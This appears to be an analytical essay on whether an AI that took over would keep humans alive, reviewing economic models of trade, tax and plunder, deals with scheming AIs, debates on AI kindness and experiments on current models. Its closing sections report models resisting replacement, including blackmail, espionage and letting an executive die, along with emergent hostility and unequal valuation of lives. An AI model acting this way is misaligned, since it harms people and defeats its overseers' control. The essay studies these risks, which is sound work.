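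None of these uses has to last. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a superintelligence would have a better option than humans for almost any job. In chess, a person and a computer playing together now do worse than the computer alone. Even if an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that were more diverse than people and took fewer resources to run. Trade would last only if people offered something that the AI could not get with fewer resources by replacing them.

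The protection could wear off without any AI deciding to end it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people and AIs as two populations that affect each other's growth. Some AIs use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. AIs that share software and hardware can all fail at once, and people help to restore them. If people favour the AIs that helped them, natural selection can favour helpfulness.

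In this model, AIs that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, even if they are not helpful enough for it to grow. When the human population declines, so do the AIs, which then do less harm. Once AIs can recover and grow without people, this protection can disappear, and the human population may die out. A takeover could remove the incentive to be helpful even before then, because AIs with all the power might force people to repair them instead of earning their help by treating people well.

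## Economic models: when a stronger AI would trade instead of take

An AI that doesn't care about people may still leave them alive if it gains more from their work than from taking their property. Economists have long studied how bandits, kings and conquerors treat people who cannot resist them. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Henry Thompson of the University of Mississippi applies that work to AI and argues that a misaligned superintelligence would take everything only under narrow conditions. His argument depends on people producing something that the AI could not get with fewer resources without them, which might be true only for a while after a takeover.

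### A game about zinc

In Thompson's model, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. In the simplest version, people still have a working government, and the AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it.

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | *E* | Their best outcome |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | *S* | −*H* |
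| The AI steals and people punish it | −*P* | −*C* |

The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if people punish it, so *S* > *E* > −*P*. People decide last. They will punish a theft if they lose less by taking back the zinc and imposing the penalty than they would from the theft (*C* < *H*). The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because *E* > −*P*. If people would lose more by punishing the theft, they will put up with it, so the AI steals.

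After a takeover, no punishment works. Thompson therefore looks for other things that might restrain the AI.

One is competition. Suppose several equally strong AIs each rule their own territory, and the game repeats indefinitely. The local AI can take everything once and earn *S*, but people then move much of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and it earns only *s* in each later period. Alternatively, it can skim a moderate amount, *T*, in every period, leaving people enough that they stay. Let *δ* be the value the AI places today on a unit of income in the next period. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), while stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI does at least as well by skimming if

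*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With invented figures of *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 2, the threshold is 6/8, so the AI skims if it values next period's income at least three-quarters as much as this period's. This result requires a rival that takes less. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but it might also be just as greedy, or agree to send refugees back.

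The same formula applies even if one AI rules everywhere and people have nowhere to go. People who lose everything have little reason to keep producing, so the AI's later income still falls to *s*. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a country's output will tax it rather than plunder it. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns developers against trying to make AIs safe by making them short-sighted, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would have more reason to plunder.

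Taxation in this model is theft that leaves people just enough to keep working, and it could amount to slavery. Thompson accepts this, but argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education wherever these raised output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. This protects people less when they are cheap to replace. Caribbean sugar planters, for example, often worked enslaved people to death because they could buy more.

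In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people produce later. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them, which is worth *I* to it, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. It pays in advance if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *β* is the share of the zinc's value that remains after the wait. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

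The AI in this game cannot threaten people who refuse to produce, but an AI with all the power could tell them to work or starve. The model also assumes that people survive if the AI ignores them, but waste heat from an indifferent AI's industry could kill them. Thompson replies that people could pay the AI to do less damage, and would have more reason to find the money if the damage were worse. But they would need something to pay with that the AI could not take.

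### When patience stops helping

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee, and the AI is short-sighted. A successful takeover guarantees that people cannot punish the AI. If a single AI rules, or a group of AIs works together, people cannot flee either. Their safety then depends on how short-sighted the AI is.

Patience protects people only if the AI would earn less after taking everything than it does by taxing them. In the example, it earns 4 a period by taxing them and 2 a period after plundering them. Suppose instead that it could clear them away, use their land and energy itself, and earn 6 a period. The threshold becomes (10 − 4)/(10 − 6) = 1.5, which no AI can meet, because *δ* is always below 1. A patient AI then has more reason than an impatient one to take everything, because it cares more about the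 later periods, when it would earn 6 instead of 4.

The model therefore also requires that people be worth more to the AI as producers than their land and energy would be without them. Thompson defends this condition in a footnote, using the idea of comparative advantage. He says that even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might prefer to leave the job to them and use its own computing power for something like interstellar engineering.

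### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo, is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates it with the energy needed to make two products.

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

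The AI makes both products with far less energy than the person does. But the energy it uses to make a video could have made four hamburgers, while the energy the person uses could have made only one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

That works as long as the person keeps the 10,000 joules. An AI that could take the energy would have enough to make 500 videos. Trading saves the AI 10 joules and stealing gets it 10,000, so stealing is a thousand times better. The person still has a comparative advantage in cat videos, but that advantage no longer gives the AI a reason to leave them their energy.

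Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts Ricardo's principle, but points out that the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded with the inhabitants and left them their land, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. He compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to getting the $77 from Arnault by selling him a single Oreo, which he can buy for less elsewhere.

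To earn the use of the cropland that feeds them, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than the computer chips that land could power. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Ordinary solar panels covering that area would generate roughly 80 kilowatts, about 800 times the power a human body uses and enough to run dozens of today's AI chips. Growing food in tanks might cut the power needed to about a kilowatt per person, but the person would still have to compete with a chip that could run an AI better than any human at nearly every task.

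Horses were once in a similar position. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of its cropland. By 1960 it had about 3 million. In Yudkowsky's account, the horses were sent to glue factories. They could still pull things, and presumably kept a comparative advantage at some jobs, but tractors and trucks had made their work worth less than their hay.

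Soares adds that an AI could rearrange the atoms of its trading partners into better partners. A reader of *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point with two castaways on an island that has exactly enough food for both. Two humans would do best to cooperate. But if one castaway is an alien that can split into two copies, it gains by killing the human as soon as it becomes the better worker, because the human's food can then feed a second alien.

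One reply to this kind of argument, in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, is that AIs may not be perfect substitutes for people. Professional chess players, for example, still have jobs even though computers have long played better than any human. But they make a living because other people enjoy watching humans play. After a takeover, they would need an audience of AIs that enjoyed this too, and the AI in Thompson's model has no such tastes.

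### What people might still sell

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein give a better reason to expect trade to last. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that it depends on which resource the AI is shortest of. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might be limited by energy or by chips. If energy limits it, people compete with it for energy, and it will do its own maintenance and let them starve. If chips limit it, people have something to offer, because they need food but not chips. The AI could give them energy or vaccines in return for looking after its server racks, and keep its chips for finding primes. As it got better at finding primes, each hour of chip time would become more valuable, and so could human help.

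This could keep people employed for a while after a takeover, but probably not indefinitely. An AI can turn energy and materials into more chips, so a shortage gives it a reason to build more factories and power stations. A robot that replaces parts in a server rack also needs far less computing power than a superintelligence, so the AI could automate the work without giving up much of its best hardware. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might remove an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That would help people only while the planet could get rid of the extra heat.

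In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a job to them or promise to pay them, rather than because they are weak or have nothing to offer. Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops and find leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. People often use the ant comparison to dismiss the idea that an AI would trade with humans, but it fails in an important way because an AI could talk to people.

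Grace accepts that people may eventually become less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Even then, she says, people could offer to get out of the way and save the AI the effort of killing them. That offer is worth only the effort it saves, which might be almost nothing for a dominant AI. People would also need somewhere to go. Nor does being able to communicate guarantee people a job, since farmers replaced horses with tractors even though horses understood instructions well enough.

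### Rights and contracts for AIs

Several writers want people to start trading with AIs before any takeover, while people still have plenty to offer. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but would risk heavy losses in trying. By default, people and such an AI face the choices below. An attack by people means shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control.

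| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But a court can enforce small contracts, and each one leaves both sides slightly better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from every completed exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

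They ignore discounting, and say that including it would only increase the number of exchanges needed to make cooperation better than attacking. That isn't true in general. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if the loss per exchange is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would still prefer to attack. These figures are illustrative. The same limit applies if each exchange carries a small risk of being the last. An AI that expected people to become useless soon would lose little future trade by attacking.

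Even when trade is worth more than war, each side should avoid attacking only if it expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that free labor would show that people mean to cooperate. To stop AIs from using their wealth to become unbeatable, Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

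These measures are meant to prevent a takeover. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference if an AI could already win while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." This is too pessimistic if the AI cares about people a little, but they are right that the contracts wouldn't save anyone.

### Would the promises last?

Another proposal is to pay AIs not to rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) begins with an AI that has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and values every extra unit of resources equally. People would have to offer this AI more than half the universe to stop it from rebelling. An AI that strongly preferred safe gains might accept far less. In one example, about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay. But the AI must think it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. If it puts its chance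 of winning at 99% and its chance of payment at 95%, no sum would be enough.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. People would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and help make later AIs safe. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world was stable and people could check whether the AI had kept the deal.

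Delaying payment gives the AI a reason to want people to remain in charge, but a takeover would probably cancel the deal. The trustees would have no way to pay, and if a different AI had seized power, it would not have agreed to the deal. One objection in the discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* is that no AI company can guarantee promises about the distant future, because it can't know whether it will still have the power to keep them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, which avoids this problem but leaves people with no claim on AIs later.

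The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposes a broader social contract between people and AIs in *Against Coercion* (2026), partly because, she argues, people cannot keep control over faster and more intelligent systems. If she is right about that, people could not enforce the contract either. AIs would have a selfish reason to honour it only while they gained from cooperating, which again depends on people having something to offer.

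People's property might be safer if many AIs shared power and relied on the same laws to protect their own. Stealing from people could then make every AI worry about its own possessions. But AIs could agree on a rule that protected only AIs, just as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free people while denying enslaved people the right to own property. AIs could also break their agreements with people as they grew stronger, as the United States did with many of the hundreds of treaties it signed with Native American nations.

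Once people's work is worth less to the AIs than the resources needed to keep people alive, someone else, such as aliens or whoever might be simulating our world, would have to make it worthwhile for the AIs to spare people. Otherwise, people's survival would depend on the AIs wanting to keep their promises or wanting people to live.

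## Arguments about values: would the AI care a little?

An AI that gained nothing from people might still want them to live. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of this, and that even a very weak preference could be enough because sparing people would use so little of the AI's resources. Soares and Yudkowsky think such a preference is very unlikely. They also think most ways an AI could care slightly about people would end badly for those people. Christiano and Soares debated this at length in the replies to Soares's posts, and the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's side more fully.

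### Christiano's case

In Christiano's narrow sense, an agent is kind if it spends some of its resources on giving whatever weak agents happen to exist what they want. He measures kindness by the share of its resources that the agent would spend this way. Someone who only enjoys how cows look is not being kind to them, because that person would prefer a field of prettier cow-shaped objects. Soares calls Christiano's version "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other connotations.

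1. People could survive if the AI spent about a trillionth of its resources on them.
2. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents.
3. Human preferences are a jumble of many parts. If an AI's preferences are too, it has many chances to end up with at least one kind part.
4. Developers train AIs to imitate human writing and to appear kind.
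5. Therefore nobody can be confident that an AI would fall below a trillionth.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A millionth is about $100 million a year, less than the World Wildlife Fund alone spends.

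The third step is that a mind with many separate wants is more likely to have at least one kind one. Suppose it has 1,000 wants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the wants are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all came from the same source, the chance would be only one in a thousand.

Christiano also argues that training would not remove such a small preference, because it hardly affects what the AI does. Whether an AI has it would then depend on quirks of how minds form, which nobody understands well. He thinks good arguments could bring the estimated chance of a little kindness down to 50% or somewhat lower, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

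### How much one example can show

Even a sample of one species can greatly change an estimate of how common pseudokindness is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that only one mind in 1,000 is pseudokind, and a 10% chance that nine in ten are. They meet one mind, picked at random, and it is pseudokind. That is 900 times more likely if nine in ten minds are pseudokind, so they should now be 99% sure that nine in ten are.

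The calculation assumes that humans and AIs come from the same pool of minds, and that the way we came to observe humans did not favour kind minds. Christiano considers the objection that people ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind. A similar objection would be fair if people predicted that AIs will love art, because only a species that loved art would think to ask. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species was kind.

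There may still be some selection bias, because a species has to cooperate in enormous numbers before it can build an AI, and kindness probably helps with that. The species that get far enough to ask whether an AI would care about them may therefore be kinder than most minds. This selection for kindness doesn't apply to an AI, since it doesn't have to build a civilisation before it exists.

The takeover is also evidence about the AI's values, because an AI that has seized power against everyone's wishes is not a typical AI. One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research gives only about a 1% chance that such an AI would spare people because of values it got from training. The reader argues that if training had made the AI care about people, and that care had survived in a superintelligence, there would have been no takeover. This seems too strong, because an AI willing to give up a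 millionth of its resources for people could easily seize power and still choose not to kill everyone afterwards.

Christiano responds similarly to the objection that an AI can't care about people because nobody knows how to align one. He argues that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without any effort to align them with anybody's welfare.

Humans are a mixed precedent, though, since they protect some animals and kill more than 80 billion others for food each year. Christiano says that people kill cows because it gets them something they want, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. An AI with no rivals would gain almost nothing by killing people, but an AI in the middle of a war might gain something it wants, as a farmer does by killing cows.

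### Where human kindness came from

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness has a peculiar history that AIs do not share. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that early humans needed to predict one another and evolved to do so by using their own brains as models of other people's, which worked because everyone's brain was much alike. As a result, we feel some of what we model in others, such as when we wince at a rock landing on someone else's toe.

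An AI has no human body and does not start with anything like a human brain. Gradient descent, the training method that improves an AI through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, has to build a model of people from scratch. The AI could become very good at predicting pain without feeling anything like it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness also depended on other particular features of our history. Early humans needed allies within their tribe and couldn't work out exactly who was related to whom, so feelings for relatives spread to other people. Aliens who could calculate relatedness more accurately might care about a relative who shared 50% of their genes, care less about one who shared 12.5%, and feel nothing for strangers. Culture mattered too, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made everyone played a large part in ending slavery. They would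 be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they consider kindness much less likely in an AI than in aliens.

Yudkowsky has elsewhere listed about ten such causes. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose ten independent causes each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given kind of mind. Kindness will turn up in one kind of mind in ten billion if it needs all ten causes, but in 65% if any one is enough. Christiano thinks the items on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions that add up, and that AIs could have others, such as being trained to imitate kind people. I think he is right about the list, since empathy could produce some kindness without religion or tribal alliances. But the supplement gives a specific reason to doubt that AIs would have empathy.

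Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default in any brain that learns from experience what to find rewarding, as mammals' brains do. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this, arguing that people easily learn to have different opinions about tofu and feta even though they look alike, and that a brain could similarly learn to distinguish someone else's pain from its own.

Christiano takes one difference between evolution and AI training more seriously. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, and it has had little time to change us since. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it becomes clever. He thinks this continued training would remove kindness only if kindness were a handicap in training, but he accepts that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually stop being kind.

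### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's other main argument would apply even if AIs did care. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI would still have to decide who counts as a person, and whether to give people what they want now or what they would want if they were wiser. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. Soares and Yudkowsky think very few of the possible choices lead to a good future.

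Soares doubts that humans are pseudokind either. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but he would rather spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He suspects that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise try to improve the aliens instead of giving them what they asked for.

People's wish to protect nature is similarly mixed up with their other values. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the supplement, points out that people campaign for pandas but ignore the giant earwig. Many would gladly wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. An AI that wanted to preserve people might be just as selective.

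Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks an AI that valued humans would probably have some ideal human in mind, which real people would fall short of. For an AI trained on text, he speculates, the ideal might be a mind far better than any of us at producing internet text. If the AI could build such minds, a slight liking for humans would give it no reason to keep real people.

Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish between giving an AI all of humanity's values at a low weight and giving it only a few fragments of them. An AI with the full set might set aside a small but good future for people, while one with fragments might build something that satisfied those fragments and had no people in it. They therefore think kind behaviour in today's models is weak evidence that an AI would save people, because it could behave well 95% of the time for many reasons that would never lead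 it to do so.

Christiano replies that helping someone in a way they can accept is not so difficult. Most people who found that a creature hated their help would try something else, and they wouldn't need a complete theory of its interests to do so. He thinks that persisting with help the creature considers as bad as murder is mostly peculiar to utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. A superintelligence could certainly find out that people don't want to be killed or replaced.

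Soares answered that people could agree to each of a series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers who adopt a foolish philosophy and have the power to commit themselves to it permanently. This is a reasonable fear about life under a well-meaning AI, but a much weaker argument that everyone would die, which is what he and Christiano disagreed about. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness would be to leave people alone with some resources. The AI would then have little to interpret, though people could still ruin things for themselves.

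The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He said the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000.

### Would the care last?

*Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a short page in the supplement, warns that an AI that started out kind might not stay kind as it changed itself. Habryka's reason is that he expects the idea of caring about existing people to stop making sense to an AI that has thought about it for long enough, just as the idea of caring for the gods did for many humans. Someone from an earlier age might be appalled that we do nothing for the spirits that make the crops grow. We stopped because we no longer thought "spirits" was a useful category, not because we became cruel to them, and an AI might decide the same about "preferences" or "existing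 people". Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he would, on reflection, give no special weight to whoever happened to be alive already.

Christiano and Greenblatt point out that this is a prediction about humans as much as AIs, and they don't believe that most people, after long reflection, would choose to let everyone die. Others in the discussion added that an AI with some kindness would foresee the danger and steer its own development away from it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports them, because if most agents try to keep their goals intact, a kind AI should try to keep its kindness. But the AI would have to notice that it was about to lose its kindness, which is harder if the change looks to it like a better understanding of what kindness means.

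Competition between AIs might also erode kindness, since AIs that devoted no resources to people would grow faster. But devoting a trillionth of its resources to them would slow an AI very little, and a patient AI could behave exactly like its ruthless rivals until the competition ended, then be kind to any people who were left.

### From slight caring to a slight share

Even if the AI cares slightly about people, in the right way, and keeps caring, it might not give them even a small share of what it has. One reader of Greenblatt's notes compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

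The outcome depends on how the AI combines its goals. For example, an AI with 100 units of resources might give its main goal a weight of 99 and people a weight of 1.

| Value of resources to the AI | Units for the main goal | Units for people |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 100 | 0 |
| Value grows with the square root | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Value grows with the logarithm | 99 | 1 |

If every unit counts equally, a unit spent on the main goal is worth 99 times as much as a unit spent on people, so people get nothing. With diminishing returns, the AI divides its resources so that the next unit would be worth the same in either use. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, this means 99/*x* = 1/*y*, where *x* goes to the main goal and *y* to people. Since *x* + *y* = 100, people get 1 unit. If value grows with the square root, then 99/√*x* = 1/√*y*, and people get only about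 0.01 units.

In the logarithmic case, an AI that gives people a weight of a trillionth would leave them a trillionth of the resources. In the square-root case, it would have to give them a weight of a millionth to leave them the same share. Choosing the logarithm also guarantees in advance that people get something, because giving them nothing then counts as infinitely bad.

Christiano suggests that an agent can also be seen as an economy of smaller agents with different wants. If each controlled its own budget, a kind one with a trillionth of the resources could spend its whole share on people. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be open-ended enough to use all the available sunlight. Such a want would leave nothing for people if the AI simply added its wants together, but separate budgets would limit it to its own share.

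An AI that adds everything it values into one total could still spare people, because they need only enough resources to stay alive, not a fixed percentage of the universe. The reader who put the chance of care from training at 1% gives the example of an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If it killed all eight billion people, it would need to use eight million stars to make up the lost points. The reader concludes that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing them.

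But that AI would kill everyone if the earlier estimates of delay are right. A month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or some 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. This AI values those stars about 3,000 times as much as all of humanity, so it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to spare us. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person's life more than the use of about three stars.

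Greenblatt replies to the fruit example that he means a different sort of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people even after learning how vast those resources were. He thinks this comes fairly naturally to minds that care about their own actions as well as about how matter ends up arranged. Even fairly utilitarian humans, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thinks this describes humans well but doesn't fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning well, since developers using that method reward a system for getting results.

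Christiano's argument needs the extra assumption that an AI would devote more resources to its minor concerns as its total resources grew. Human behavior gives this some support, since people tend to spend more on their minor concerns as they get richer. But an AI could care about humanity quite a lot by ordinary standards, enough to give up millions of stars, and still let everyone die because it would gain billions of stars by doing so.

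### Active dislike

If a dominant AI has almost nothing to gain by killing people, a slight dislike of them could decide their fate as easily as a slight liking. Christiano acknowledges this, and suggests that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre or might "just not like humans very much". He considers such preferences a more likely cause of human extinction than complete indifference.

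One participant in the discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of a nastier human trait, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or having arbitrary power over others. The question is awkward for Christiano because humans are as good an example of cruelty as of kindness. He replied that an AI has nothing to gain from spite during training, so it would be much less likely than humans to develop it as an instinct, and that any threats it made would probably be a calculated tactic. The participant suggested that spite could still emerge if developers trained AIs against one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

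Greenblatt thinks an AI's active motives to kill people add about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. His figures are low partly because he expects an AI that had reflected on its values to care about something less specific than the people alive at the time. If so, the AI would also be less likely to be kind to those people.

An AI might care about people a little and also be hostile to them. If it added the two feelings together, the stronger one would determine how it treated people. If each feeling instead controlled a separate share of the AI's resources, people might survive, but in conditions shaped partly by the hostility.

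### The premise that divides them

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. Christiano agrees that indifference would be deadly, and thinks people should try hard to avoid a takeover whether or not it would kill them. Their estimates of the odds are also closer than they sound. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. Soares was not sure he would put the chance of everyone ending up dead above 90%, although the supplement's page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls that outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

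Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about how easily minds come to respect the wishes of weaker ones. Soares finds it much easier to believe that many of the AIs people might build would care a tiny bit about satisfying people's preferences in some sense than that they would do so in a sense that did people any good. Christiano thinks the helpful kind of caring is fairly simple and that many different minds could arrive at it, because it mostly involves asking others what they want and not doing things to them that they would hate. Soares thinks it is one particular human version of caring among a great many possible ones, and he doubts that even humans live up to it.

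## Experiments: how current models treat people

Researchers can test the disagreement between Christiano and Soares only on today's AI models. Most of these are large language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to act as helpful assistants. Researchers have asked them which lives they value more, staged situations in which they could hurt someone, and retrained them to see what changed. None of these experiments puts a model in the position of an AI that has already taken over, with little to fear from people and almost nothing to gain by killing them. A model's answers about people may also be a poor guide to its behavior.

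### Hostility from a narrow lesson

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained several models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, recounts that the models then began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The retrained GPT-4o gave malicious answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans.

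Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore apparently came from what the examples implied about their author. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program without mentioning them is probably malicious in other ways too, and the models seem to have learned to imitate that broader character as well as the code.

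Indifference doesn't explain a wish to enslave people, but the result also counts against Christiano's argument. He relies on a mind having many separate wants, and his argument is much weaker if those wants share a source. Here a single narrow lesson shifted many attitudes at once, which suggests they might. The same link could benefit people if training produced a decent character overall.

These results cover only the model's written answers. Most weren't hostile, and the model didn't have to give anything up to produce the ones that were, so the experiment doesn't show that it would make a sacrifice to hurt people.

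### The weights models give to lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values more systematically by making models choose. They showed 23 models pairs of short descriptions of the world, drawn from a set of 500, and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped, then gave every outcome a score with an average μ and a variance σ². In their formula, the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

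Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. The largest models were fairly consistent. In fewer than 1% of sampled triples did they go round in a circle, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

To compare how models value lives, the team varied the number of lives in each group and fitted a curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *U* is the score and *N* is the number of lives. They then looked for the numbers at which two groups scored the same. GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

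These ratios are disturbing, but the fact that GPT-4o gave human lives any weight matters more for people's fate after a takeover. An indifferent model would have had no exchange rate to measure, since the number of people alive would not have affected its choices. The result therefore supports Christiano, though only as evidence of what models say. Larger models also tended to disfavor outcomes that would give an AI power by force, though a few capable ones did not.

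The curve's logarithmic shape is less comforting, because going from one survivor to eight million adds about 70% as much value as going from one to eight billion (ln(8 million) is 15.9 and ln(8 billion) is 22.8). An AI that valued lives this way might keep a small population and use the rest of the planet for something else. However, this extrapolates very far from a questionnaire.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) challenges the idea that such preferences belong to the model. It found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the deployment context, meaning the job and setting in which the model is used, and it also tested whether exchange rates shift. If a model ranks countries differently in different jobs, its answers are a weak basis for predicting what it would do if it ruled the world.

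Models may also fit their answers to what people seem to want. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tries to get around this by asking models in difficult scenarios for two choices, one with thoughts to show users and one with "true inner thoughts". But models write both on request, so they could make up the "true inner thoughts" too.

### Staged emergencies

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models controlled simulated creatures that needed energy to live. When two creatures were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other one in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. The published averages fit six trials for each version, so GPT-4o probably attacked five times in one version and once in the other. Anthropic's Claude models put sharing ahead of their own survival. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor put sharing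 first, whatever the wording. The study shows that models from the same period can behave very differently in the same emergency, but the victims were other AI agents, so it supports neither side in the dispute over whether AIs would be kind to people.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", models chose harmful actions to reach their goals, though all the human victims were fictional. Models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to cause harm, including by blackmail and corporate espionage, according to text from the study reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Some models cancelled it and let him die. Anthropic attributed such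 choices to deliberate strategy rather than confusion.

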